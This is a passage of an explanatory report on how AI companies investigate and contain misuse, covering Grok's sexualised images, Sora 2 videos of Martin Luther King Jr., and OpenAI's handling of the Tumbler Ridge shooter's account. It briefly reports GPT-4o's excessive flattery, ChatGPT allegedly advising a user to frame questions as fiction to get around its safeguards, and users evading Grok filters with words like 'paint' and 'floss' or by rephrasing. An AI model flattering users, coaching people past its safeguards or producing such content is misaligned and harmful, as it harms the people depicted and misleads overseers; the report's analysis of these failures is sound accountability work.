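- The settings. These include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the output, and the random seed, the number from which that randomness starts. With a different seed, an image model will usually make a different picture from the same request.
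- The whole conversation in order, with uploads and timestamps. A request that looks innocent alone may be the last step in talking the model out of a refusal.
- Classifier scores and the thresholds that applied. A score just below the threshold suggests that the setting was too lenient. A score near zero suggests that the classifier didn't recognise the problem at all, and a stricter setting wouldn't have helped much.
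- A change log for the model, the system prompt and the safeguards.

The change log needs to include changes that looked harmless. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised edit is detectable, and recording who opens them. They also advise companies to save outside material, such as user reports and news coverage. Saving this material is urgent when misuse goes viral, because people delete posts that attract attention.

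Even with a complete record, staff may not be able to reproduce the output. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time. Staff who try the prompt 20 times have a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). They need about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once. Yet if a million people each send that prompt once, about 20,000 of them will get a harmful answer. A company that says it couldn't reproduce a result should therefore say how many times it tried.

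### Privacy and deletion

Keeping these logs conflicts with users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and the vast majority of these conversations have nothing to do with misuse. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, still advises organisations to retain prompts, outputs and the identity behind each interaction, but to treat the logs as sensitive data. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to collect only what they need. They warn that removing names helps less than it seems to, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data.

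One compromise is to delete records on a schedule. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it had detected a violation. The longer period applies only to violations the company detected. If the classifiers missed a conversation and the harm comes to light six weeks later, the record may be gone when investigators want to see what the classifiers missed.

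Ezell and colleagues suggest storing data for longer in riskier settings, even before anyone reports an incident. They also argue that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse among customers whose contracts rule out storage altogether. Investigators may have no data to examine if one of these customers misuses the product.

When an investigation starts, staff should suspend automatic deletion for the accounts and dates involved. Suspending it for everyone would preserve more evidence, but it would also keep millions of conversations that users expected to be deleted. Individual deletion requests are harder, because whether a company can refuse one depends on the applicable law and on what the company has promised. Its lawyers need to answer within hours, before an automated process removes the data.

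### Reconstructing what happened

Investigators then build a timeline of when the misuse began, when the company noticed and when it ended. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" in a European Commission reporting form could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For an image on a social network, the two dates can be far apart. In their own template, people mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which is good practice for internal documents too.

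Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into the system's design, the circumstances of its use, and the errors the model made along the way. In a misuse case, investigators also need to work out which safeguard should have stopped the request and why it didn't.

Outsiders can sometimes measure part of the misuse. On January 2, 2026, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies to other posts, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. In a typical case involving minors, a teenager posted a photo of herself with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and strangers replied asking Grok to put her in a bikini, which it did.

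This pattern suggests that both the product and its users contributed to the misuse. Anyone could edit a stranger's photo by replying to it, and the edited image appeared publicly below the original. Only xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok and owns X, could check which safeguards had run on those requests and what the results were.

### Estimating how many images Grok made

X and xAI did not respond when The New York Times asked for comment on its estimate. The news agency AFP reported in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) that xAI sent it an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". The best-known figures therefore come from outside the two companies.

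The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million or so that Grok produced in 11 days from December 29, 2025. These were images that Grok had posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), so they leave out anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. An AI model classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced CCDH's table, in which the estimated total is 3,002,712. That figure implies an unrounded base of about 4.62 million images:

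12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 0.65

0.65 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives the size of that effect:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0034

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.66 percentage points. Multiplied by 4.62 million, that is about 30,000 images either way. Sampling error alone gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million, so "about 3 million" is a fair summary, and the last five digits of 3,002,712 are not meaningful.

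The figure for children is much less certain than the overall total, with a relative error of nearly 20% compared with 1%. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338. Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X, so the total would have changed by about 2,300 if reviewers had judged ten images differently. For a rare event, the standard error is roughly the square root of the count, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √101, or about 20 images. Scaled up, the margin is about 4,500 images either way, so the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

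To bring it down to 5%, CCDH would have needed to find about 1,500 such images, which would have required a random sample of around 300,000. A company with access to every image can work more efficiently by running a classifier over all of them, having specialists check what it flags, and taking a random sample of the rest to estimate how many it missed.

### Errors that a bigger sample would not fix

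CCDH relied on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge the images, with an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really belong in the category, with recall, the share of images in the category that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The true number is the flagged number times precision, divided by recall. If both rates are 95%, the errors cancel out and the total stays at 3.0 million. But a model with perfect precision and 90.5% recall also has an F1 of 95%, and the true total would then be about 3.3 million. With the two rates swapped, it would be about 2.7 million. Classifier error could therefore be ten times as large as the sampling error. Even this range assumes that the score applies to the "sexualised" label and that CCDH tested the model on images like those on X.

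People checked all the images of children by hand, which should have removed most false positives but couldn't recover images the model had missed. CCDH also counted only people who were "clearly under the age of 18", according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, so it could easily have missed older teenagers. Both omissions would make the 23,000 figure too low. It would also be too low if drawings count, since Red Hot Cyber reported a separate estimate of about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

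By contrast, Bouchaud found only 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing among the 20,000 in the AI Forensics collection, after using a different AI model to pick out people who looked 18 or younger. Most of those images date from before the surge. The lower count may reflect the dates, the way each group judged age, or both.

The definition of "sexualised" was broad. As quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it covered sexual positions and sexual fluids, but also anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so it couldn't tell how many images were edits of real people, whether a photo was already sexualised before Grok changed it, or whether the person shown had agreed.

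Some accounts of the study left these limits out. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) called all 3 million images non-consensual, and MLex called them deepfakes. CCDH did not measure how many images were non-consensual, so a company would be wrong to repeat the 3 million figure as a count of victims. Many of the images probably were non-consensual deepfakes. The prompts that Bouchaud collected often contained "her", "remove" and "bikini", and the women who posted angry replies clearly hadn't consented.

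### Why The New York Times got 1.8 million

Conger and colleagues published a lower estimate on the same day as CCDH. They used one AI model to find images that included women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, and they checked a selection by hand. They then applied the resulting share to the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days.

| | Images examined | Dates of the images | What counted | Share |
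|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | 11 days from December 29 | Men, women or children, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7 | Women, in images of a sexual nature | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 – January 1 | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |

The headline estimates conflict less than they appear to. In Bouchaud's collection, 81% of the images with people in minimal clothing showed women. If the same was true of CCDH's 3 million sexualised images, about 2.4 million showed women, which closes roughly half the gap with The Times. The rest of the gap probably exists because CCDH counted swimwear and The Times made what it called a conservative estimate. The Times's sample was 26 times as large as CCDH's, which doesn't make its estimate more accurate because sampling error was already the smallest problem.

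xAI could have produced better numbers than any of these. Its records should show which requests came with a photo, how often Grok refused, how many accounts took part and roughly how many different people appeared in the pictures. Consent would still be hard to establish, though a request to undress someone in a stranger's post is strong evidence that there was none. The company could also have tracked how long the images stayed up. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on January 15, Engadget reported, and that even after X removed a post, the image itself still opened for anyone who had its direct address.

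## Limiting the harm: which controls to change and how fast

X could delete images, but people kept asking Grok for new ones. A company in that position has to limit what its product can do, usually before it understands exactly what went wrong. These fast measures are called containment, and most of them also restrict people who weren't misusing the product.

### Containment and repair

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a framework for restricting a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They had catastrophes in mind, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen, but most of their options suit ordinary misuse too. They sort them into five groups:

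- restrictions on users, either by blocking some or by admitting only an approved list
- limits on how often people can use the model
- restrictions on features or capabilities, including filters on outputs
- restrictions on particular uses, such as high-stakes applications
- shutdown, from withdrawing the model to destroying it

None of these works on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

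O'Brien and colleagues separate containment from remediation, which fixes the cause. If a user has designed a pathogen with the model, the company can contain the harm by closing the account, but remediation means changing the model so that it won't help the next user. That can take much longer, because staff have to test that the repair works and hasn't created new problems. If the design is already circulating, it's too late to contain that design, but tighter access can still stop other people from making more. Similarly, X could stop Grok from making another picture of someone, but it couldn't recall the copies that people had saved.

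A company can combine several options. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people start using the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. It can do that within hours only because it had listed the exceptions beforehand.

### What each option costs

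Companies have published few measurements of how long these changes take, so the speeds below are estimates. They assume staff already have the necessary tools. O'Brien and colleagues don't list the system prompt, but it belongs here because it is often the quickest control to change.

| Option | Likely speed | Cost to legitimate users | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses it | The same model may be available elsewhere in the product |
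| Restrict it to some users | Hours to a day | People who can't pay or prove their age lose access | Some abusers qualify |
| Restrict it by country | Hours to days | People there lose lawful uses too | Users can disguise their location, and images cross borders |
| Add a filter | Hours for a word list, days or weeks for a new classifier | Some innocent requests fail | Users reword the request |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The model may become overcautious on other topics | The model follows the instruction unevenly |
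| Ban accounts | Minutes per account | Some bans are mistakes | People open new accounts, and others copy them |
| Restore an older model | Hours to days | Users lose improvements, and some applications may break | The older model may have the same weakness |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Other behaviour may change | Users may find a new way around it |

Switching off a feature is the most dependable choice, because nobody has to train a system to recognise harmful requests. It can also be fast. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of toxic posts, and that Meta withdrew its language model Galactica within three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

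Limiting a feature to paying users is a weaker control. When xAI did this with Grok, Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, objected that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that payment records help identify offenders only after they have made the image. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos Grok users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. Nolan (2026) reported both objections in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Still, a fee probably deters many people who are only copying a trend, and they may be most of the users when misuse goes viral. It does much less to deter someone with a grudge.

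Companies that block content by country have to update those blocks when laws change. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which digitally undress people, took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. A company that blocks such images only where they are illegal now has to check its settings for 27 countries. Governments may also impose blocks themselves, and these tend to be less targeted. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of January 10, 2026. This also cut off people who used it only to write code or answer questions.

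X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that users got past Grok's safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss" (*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026; PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses). xAI's existing filters included classifiers that looked for particular words, such as "child". Rewording a request is less likely to get past a filter that examines the finished picture. But that filter has to determine whether the person shown is real and how old they are, and it can't detect whether they consented.

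OpenAI's repair of its excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 allows a rare comparison between a faster fix and a slower one, although the problem was a malfunction, not misuse. According to the company, staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring an older model would probably not have solved Grok's problem. People were already using Grok to undress women in pictures in May 2025, when it still ran on an image model called Aurora. xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine that July. The new model was better at preserving a person's face, so going back to Aurora might have made the pictures less convincing.

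Bans and usage limits, like account reviews, do little when many people each misuse a product only a few times. If 100,000 people each make one image, for example, a limit of ten per person stops none of them. xAI had noted in its privacy assessment that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, and it relied on limiting how much people could do without logging in, so that it could identify and ban abusers. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI hadn't considered what would happen if a large number of users made sexualised deepfakes.

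### Why companies hesitate

O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to act too late or not at all, mostly for commercial reasons. Withdrawing a model can break applications that other businesses have built on it. The developer then loses income and some of its reputation, and customers may move permanently to a competitor. A sudden withdrawal could also breach any contracts that promise a minimum level of service.

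Competition makes this worse, because a cautious company may lose customers to a rival that leaves the same weakness in place. The company may also expect open-weight models to match its own soon, which would make a withdrawal less effective.

Companies also have a good reason to hesitate, because alarms are often false and shutting down a product after each one would harm many users needlessly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest low thresholds for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high threshold for shutdown. They recommend deciding in advance who may order each step and writing the right to restrict a model into customer contracts. They also suggest considering shared authority to stop an AI model, similar to how some factories let any worker on the production line stop it.

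These reasons explain a reluctance to withdraw a whole model better than they explain the delay with Grok. xAI could have stopped strangers from editing people's photos in public replies and left the rest of the chatbot alone, probably within hours. That change seems unlikely to have hurt any business. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada later went further, recommending that the companies suspend Grok Imagine in all their products until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies replied that a suspension wasn't warranted, citing the safeguards they had added since.

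### A clock with five points

To judge how quickly a company responded, outsiders need to establish five dates:

1. **First known misuse** is the earliest example that anyone can date. It often moves back as people search old posts.
2. **First public report** is the earliest article, study or widely read complaint about the misuse.
3. **Company acknowledgement** is when the company first says publicly that it knows. Staff may have known for weeks.
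4. **First restriction** is the first change to what users can do with the product. Deleting posts and banning individuals don't count, because everyone else can carry on as before.
5. **Full restriction** is when the harmful use no longer works for any user, by any route, in any country where the product is available. A company can announce this on a given day, but only testing can show that it has happened.

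Software companies often quote a "time to patch", meaning how long they took to fix a flaw. Readers can't interpret the number unless they know which of these points it runs between. A company will want to measure from when it acknowledged the problem to its first restriction, because that gives the shortest interval it can defend. A victim might count from the first public report and think the problem still isn't fixed.

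### The Grok restrictions

People could reach Grok's image tools in three ways: by tagging xAI's @Grok account in a reply to a post on X, by using a Grok chat inside X, or by going to the separate Grok app or website. The @Grok account's answers were public by default, but images from the other two routes stayed private unless the user shared them.

The @Grok account had been able to edit photos since about April 2025. On May 6, the technology site 404 Media reported that it would publicly undress women in photos when users asked. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that many complaints followed.

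The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the problem occurred mainly through @Grok on X, although news coverage tended to treat the button as the cause. The button made editing easier, but it sent users to Grok's website. People didn't need it to tag @Grok, so removing it would not have affected the public replies.

X and xAI told the Commissioner that they became aware of the problem on December 28. X started its crisis protocol that day, and the two companies began searching for images that broke their rules. They also suspended some accounts. The @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls, but that account mostly posts what the chatbot writes, so it's debatable whether the apology counts as an acknowledgement by the companies. A spokesperson for X had commented by January 5.

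The first restriction came on the night of Thursday, January 8, according to NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction*, though many outlets reported it on January 9. It required people who tagged @Grok to have a paid subscription to create or edit images. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Friday that the separate app still made pictures for free. X's own editor also stayed open. Tech Brew (2026) described simple workarounds found by The Verge, such as selecting a picture and clicking "Edit image". In the X app, a long press on the picture did the same, and users could then post the result. Nolan's report that the vast majority of users had lost access was therefore correct only for @Grok's replies.

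On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to all X users, including paying ones. X also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in countries where such images are illegal. Users elsewhere could apparently still ask for a new image of a real person in a bikini, provided it wasn't an edited photo.

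| Route | After January 8 | After January 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from @Grok | Paying users only | Edits of real people into revealing clothing blocked for everyone |
| X's own editor | Open and free | Blocked, by the companies' later account, but a reporter still got results |
| Separate Grok app and website | Open and free | Same as for X's own editor |
| Particular countries | No national limits from X | Generating such images blocked on X only where they are illegal |

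X had blocked these images in some countries, including the UK. TechSpot reported that The Verge could still use free accounts there to undress real women in photos, often just by rephrasing the request.

The companies later gave the Canadian regulator a slightly different timeline. They said that on January 8 xAI had introduced the payment rule and also blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and that on January 14 it had extended the block to the other routes. If so, the block, which was the more important change, went largely unreported for six days.

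Some evidence supports this. The Privacy Commissioner cited an analysis by AI Forensics, which found people in minimal clothing in over half of Grok's images around the New Year, but in close to 10% by January 13 and 14. The drop could be due to a block on @Grok or to the payment rule, which changed who was making the requests.

xAI later stopped free users from making images in the main image section of its separate app and website as well. News reports put that change at around March 19, ten weeks after the similar rule for @Grok.

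Depending on the two points chosen, the response to Grok looks very fast or very slow:

- From 404 Media's report in May to the payment rule took 247 days.
- From December 28, when the companies say they became aware, to the announcement of January 14 took 17 days.
- From December 28 to the payment rule took 11 days.
- Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, and the payment rule followed three days later.

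The Privacy Commissioner of Canada judged the response "insufficient and untimely" based on the 11-day interval. X called its action "swift" in its own privacy assessment, but was apparently referring to how quickly it removed images, not to that interval.

### Sora 2 and Martin Luther King Jr.

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos from written descriptions, along with a social media app for sharing them. The app required users to get permission before using a living person's likeness but had no such rule for historical figures. Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in early October his daughter, Bernice King, publicly asked people to stop.

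On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate said in a joint statement that some users had made disrespectful videos of King and that OpenAI had paused videos depicting him at the estate's request. The pause would last while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. Representatives of other historical figures could also ask OpenAI to exclude those figures.

This restriction was much smaller than the one Grok needed. The company only had to recognise one famous man by name and appearance, and most users lost very little. But the families of other historical figures had to find out about the videos and complain, and some figures have nobody left to complain for them.

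According to TechInformed, OpenAI had also opened Sora 2 to outside developers on October 6 through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. OpenAI didn't mention the API when it announced the pause, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the pause covered it.

OpenAI has since closed the app, a decision it announced on March 24, 2026. The app had raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere (AP, 2026), but the company gave other reasons for closing it. It wanted to narrow its focus and save staff and computing resources, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also cited growing demand for computing. The closure therefore shouldn't count as the last step in containing the King videos, although it ended them in the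 app.

The Sora discontinuation shows how long an orderly shutdown can take. The website and app closed on April 26, about a month after the announcement. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the end date for the API. Developers who had built on the model got six months' notice, which would be far too long in an emergency.

### The two cases compared

| | Grok | Sora 2 |
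|---|---|---|
| First known misuse | By May 2025 | Between September 30 and early October 2025 |
| First public report | May 6, 2025, with a much larger wave from late December | Early October 2025 |
| Company acknowledgement | December 28, 2025, if the chatbot's apology counts; otherwise by January 5, 2026 | October 16, 2025, at the latest |
| First restriction | January 8, 2026 | October 16, 2025, at the latest |
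| Full restriction | Announced on January 14, 2026, but not demonstrated by June 11 | October 16, 2025, for King, if the pause worked; none announced for all historical figures |
| What became of the product | Image generation continues, with more limits | The app closed on April 26, 2026 |

OpenAI announced its first restriction 16 days after it released Sora 2, and xAI introduced its own 15 or 16 days after it added the "Edit Image" button. These intervals are similar, but they don't measure how much harm people did in that time. By The New York Times's estimate, each extra day let people make about 200,000 more sexualised images of women with Grok. Nobody has published a comparable count of King videos.

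The dates also don't show when staff first knew, which only the companies' internal messages could establish. The date X and xAI gave a regulator, December 28, is more than seven months after the first news report. An employee may have read that report in May, or seen user complaints even earlier.

The dates also don't show why a company acted when it did. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom had given X until January 9 to respond. The payment rule took effect the night before. The timing suggests a reaction to the deadline, but the engineers may have finished then, or the decision may have had another cause. Ofcom (2026) called the measures of January 14 "a welcome development" and kept investigating what had gone wrong.

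A short interval may also mean only that the company chose an easy restriction. A company can block one name sooner than it can recognise every real person in a photograph, and charging for a feature is quicker than making it safe. Ranking companies by the time to their first restriction would give them a reason to start with whatever they can announce soonest.

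## Deciding when to tell the police

Restricting a product makes it less useful to the next person who wants to misuse it, but it doesn't stop someone who already has a plan and a gun. When staff find a user who may be preparing to hurt people, they can close the account. They also have to decide whether to make a law enforcement referral, which means reporting a user to the police on the company's own initiative. (Answering a police request for data is a separate matter.)

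### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Staff who reviewed the conversations disagreed about them. According to Giansante's commentary for a Canadian internet policy clinic, *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, some saw signs of real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police. Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders decided the case didn't meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police.

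The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar. On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in British Columbia. She then killed five students, a teacher's aide and herself at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, according to The Canadian Press (2026).

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, only after the attack. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, the provincial government said that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the account, and later asked them for an RCMP contact. OpenAI's staff may not have connected the shooter with the account before the meeting.

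After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The ban had therefore achieved little, because she carried on in the second account and nobody outside the company knew there was anything to watch for.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI could have alerted the police and potentially prevented the shooting. The police would have had almost eight months to act, but their options would have depended on what was in the chats and what else they knew about the shooter, so nobody can say whether a referral would have saved anyone. The New York Times (2026) reported that survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over its decision not to alert the police.

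In September 2026 Mother Jones published what it said were details of the chats. ChatGPT had allegedly given a vivid description of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised the user to present her questions as fiction to get around its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) pointed out that the magazine did not disclose its sources. If the report is accurate and staff read those exchanges in June 2025, they had evidence of a malfunction as well as misuse.

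### What OpenAI changed before and after the shooting

On February 26, 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). She added that if OpenAI discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police.

OpenAI had made its criteria for what reviewers need to see more flexible, because someone may be about to commit an attack without ever discussing its target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Her letter came 16 days after the shooting, so at least part of this change came before the shooting.

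| Subject | In place by the time of the letter | Promised in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Referral criteria | Reviewers don't need a stated target, means and timing | Keep strengthening the criteria with the Canadian government and experts, and be transparent about reports to the police |
| Difficult cases | Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess them | Work with government and industry on best practices for referrals |
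| Police contacts | None mentioned for Canada | Direct points of contact with Canadian police |
| Users in distress | ChatGPT directs people to support | More help specific to the user's country or region |
| Banned users who return | A detection system, which missed the shooter's second account | Better detection, with priority for the most dangerous offenders |
| Automated flags | Existing thresholds | Periodic checks of those thresholds |

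When OpenAI loosened the criteria, it could have reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary didn't mention any such review. It would have taken far less work than screening new conversations, since staff had already read the banned accounts' conversations and, in at least one case, argued about them.

Her statement about what OpenAI would do now describes the protocol as it stood after the shooting, "with the benefit of our continued learnings". It doesn't establish that the criteria in force on February 9 would have led to a referral.

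The basic standard has hardly changed. In April 2026 OpenAI still said it notified the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". An attack almost eight months away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would now refer the account, its reviewers must either interpret "imminent" loosely or have seen something in the chats that suggested an earlier attack, and the published criteria are too general to show which.

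The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for not alerting the police, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported.

### Why nearly all automated flags are false alarms

A company can't send every flag to the police, because nearly all of them could be false alarms. In an invented example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 120 of whom will attack someone, and an automated system flags 99% of those 120 and only 0.1% of everyone else. That system is probably better than any real one, yet it would flag about 1.2 million harmless users along with about 119 real attackers.

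The system flags about 119 of the 120 real threats. It also flags 0.1% of the other 1.2 billion users, which is 1.2 million people. The chance that a flagged user is a real threat is therefore:

119 / (119 + 1,200,000) ≈ 0.0001

About one flag in 10,000 is real. The system wrongly flags only one harmless user in 1,000, but there are ten million harmless users for every dangerous one. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help, because it would find only one more attacker. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove more than a million false flags, and about one flag in 1,000 would then be real.

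This is why companies have people review flagged cases before deciding whether to contact the police. At OpenAI, reviewers look at the cases first, and investigators then examine the most worrying ones.

Suppose the first reviewers send investigators 90% of the real threats and 1% of the false alarms. Of the cases they receive, the investigators then refer 90% of the real threats and 2% of the false alarms to the police.

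| Stage | Real threats | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 119 | 1,200,000 | 0.01% |
| First review | 107 | 12,000 | 0.9% |
| Referral to the police | 96 | 240 | 29% |

Two rounds of careful review turn a nearly useless signal into one the police could follow up, but they are slow and expensive. If the first review took three minutes per flag, it would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person, and some of the threats would need a faster response. Even after both reviews, seven in ten referrals would concern somebody harmless, and the company would have missed 24 of the 120 attackers.

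The real figures would probably be worse, because both groups read the same text and a convincing piece of fiction may fool both.

Base rates are a weaker excuse for the decision in the Tumbler Ridge case, because reviewers had already read the chats and some wanted to call the police. The case should be compared with the other accounts that OpenAI banned for violence after a similar disagreement, rather than with all flagged accounts. OpenAI could easily have referred every one of those accounts to the police if there were 20, but it would have had to choose among them if there were 20,000. It hasn't published the number.

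### Where to set the threshold

If the investigators in the invented example became more willing to call the police, and referred 95% of the real threats and 5% of the false alarms, they would refer about five more attackers and 360 more harmless people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a referral.

A missed threat can lead to many deaths, as it did at Tumbler Ridge. A wrongful referral may lead only to a short conversation on a doorstep, but it can also bring armed officers to the home of someone who is mentally ill, or put an innocent person in jail. A low threshold for telling the police is dangerous if they treat every referral as an emergency. It is easier to defend if they first check what they already know about the person.

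Referrals also affect users who aren't reported. Users tell chatbots about violent thoughts they would never act on, and some may stop if they expect the police to read the conversation. Some would lose a harmless outlet, and others might lose their only encouragement to get help. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so it is a reason for caution but not enough to determine the threshold for referrals.

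Giansante argues that companies shouldn't set their own threshold. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. AI companies have no comparable duty in Canada, and she thinks their incentives favour doing nothing. The comparison supports having a rule, but it is less helpful for deciding what the rule should be, because a reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript, while a doctor has usually met the patient and can ask another question.

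A company could instead let outsiders make the final decision. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to Giansante. Such a panel would have no commercial reason to stay silent and could gain experience from several companies' cases. However, more people would read private chats, and the panel would see only those a company chose to send.

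OpenAI already alerts some parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults nominate a trusted contact. Contacting a relative may seem gentler than calling the police, but it could be dangerous when a user threatens violence, because the relative may be the target. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, killed two members of her own family.

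### What Canada has required so far

Canada has not yet required anything new. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned after the shooting that regulation could follow if OpenAI didn't act quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. The government introduced a bill on June 10, 2026. On December 5 it was still before a House of Commons committee, which won't consider amendments until the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

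The clauses on chatbots in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would not oblige a company to call the police about a planned attack. They would require two other things:

- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
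- The company must tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide when to notify the police. It must also report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances.

The words "if any" mean a company could comply by reporting that it has no criteria. The first requirement might not have helped in June 2025 either, because describing a scenario isn't the same as expressing an intention. That requirement also conflicts with OpenAI's reported practice of continuing conversations about suicide.

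A duty to notify the police could come later. The bill would let the government add measures by regulation for when a user expresses an intention to kill, and that wording seems broad enough to include referring the user to the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also wants Ottawa to change the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor, thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

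Other critics fear that companies will refer too many users to the police. An Epoch Times opinion piece, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argued that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor chats more and report more of them. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* explains that the bill doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt someone who expresses a violent intention unless some system recognises it. The company would then have a record of the threat, and after an attack it would have to explain why it hadn't shared it. So the critics are right that the bill gives companies an incentive to report more, even though it doesn't order them to report.

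### OpenAI's October disclosure

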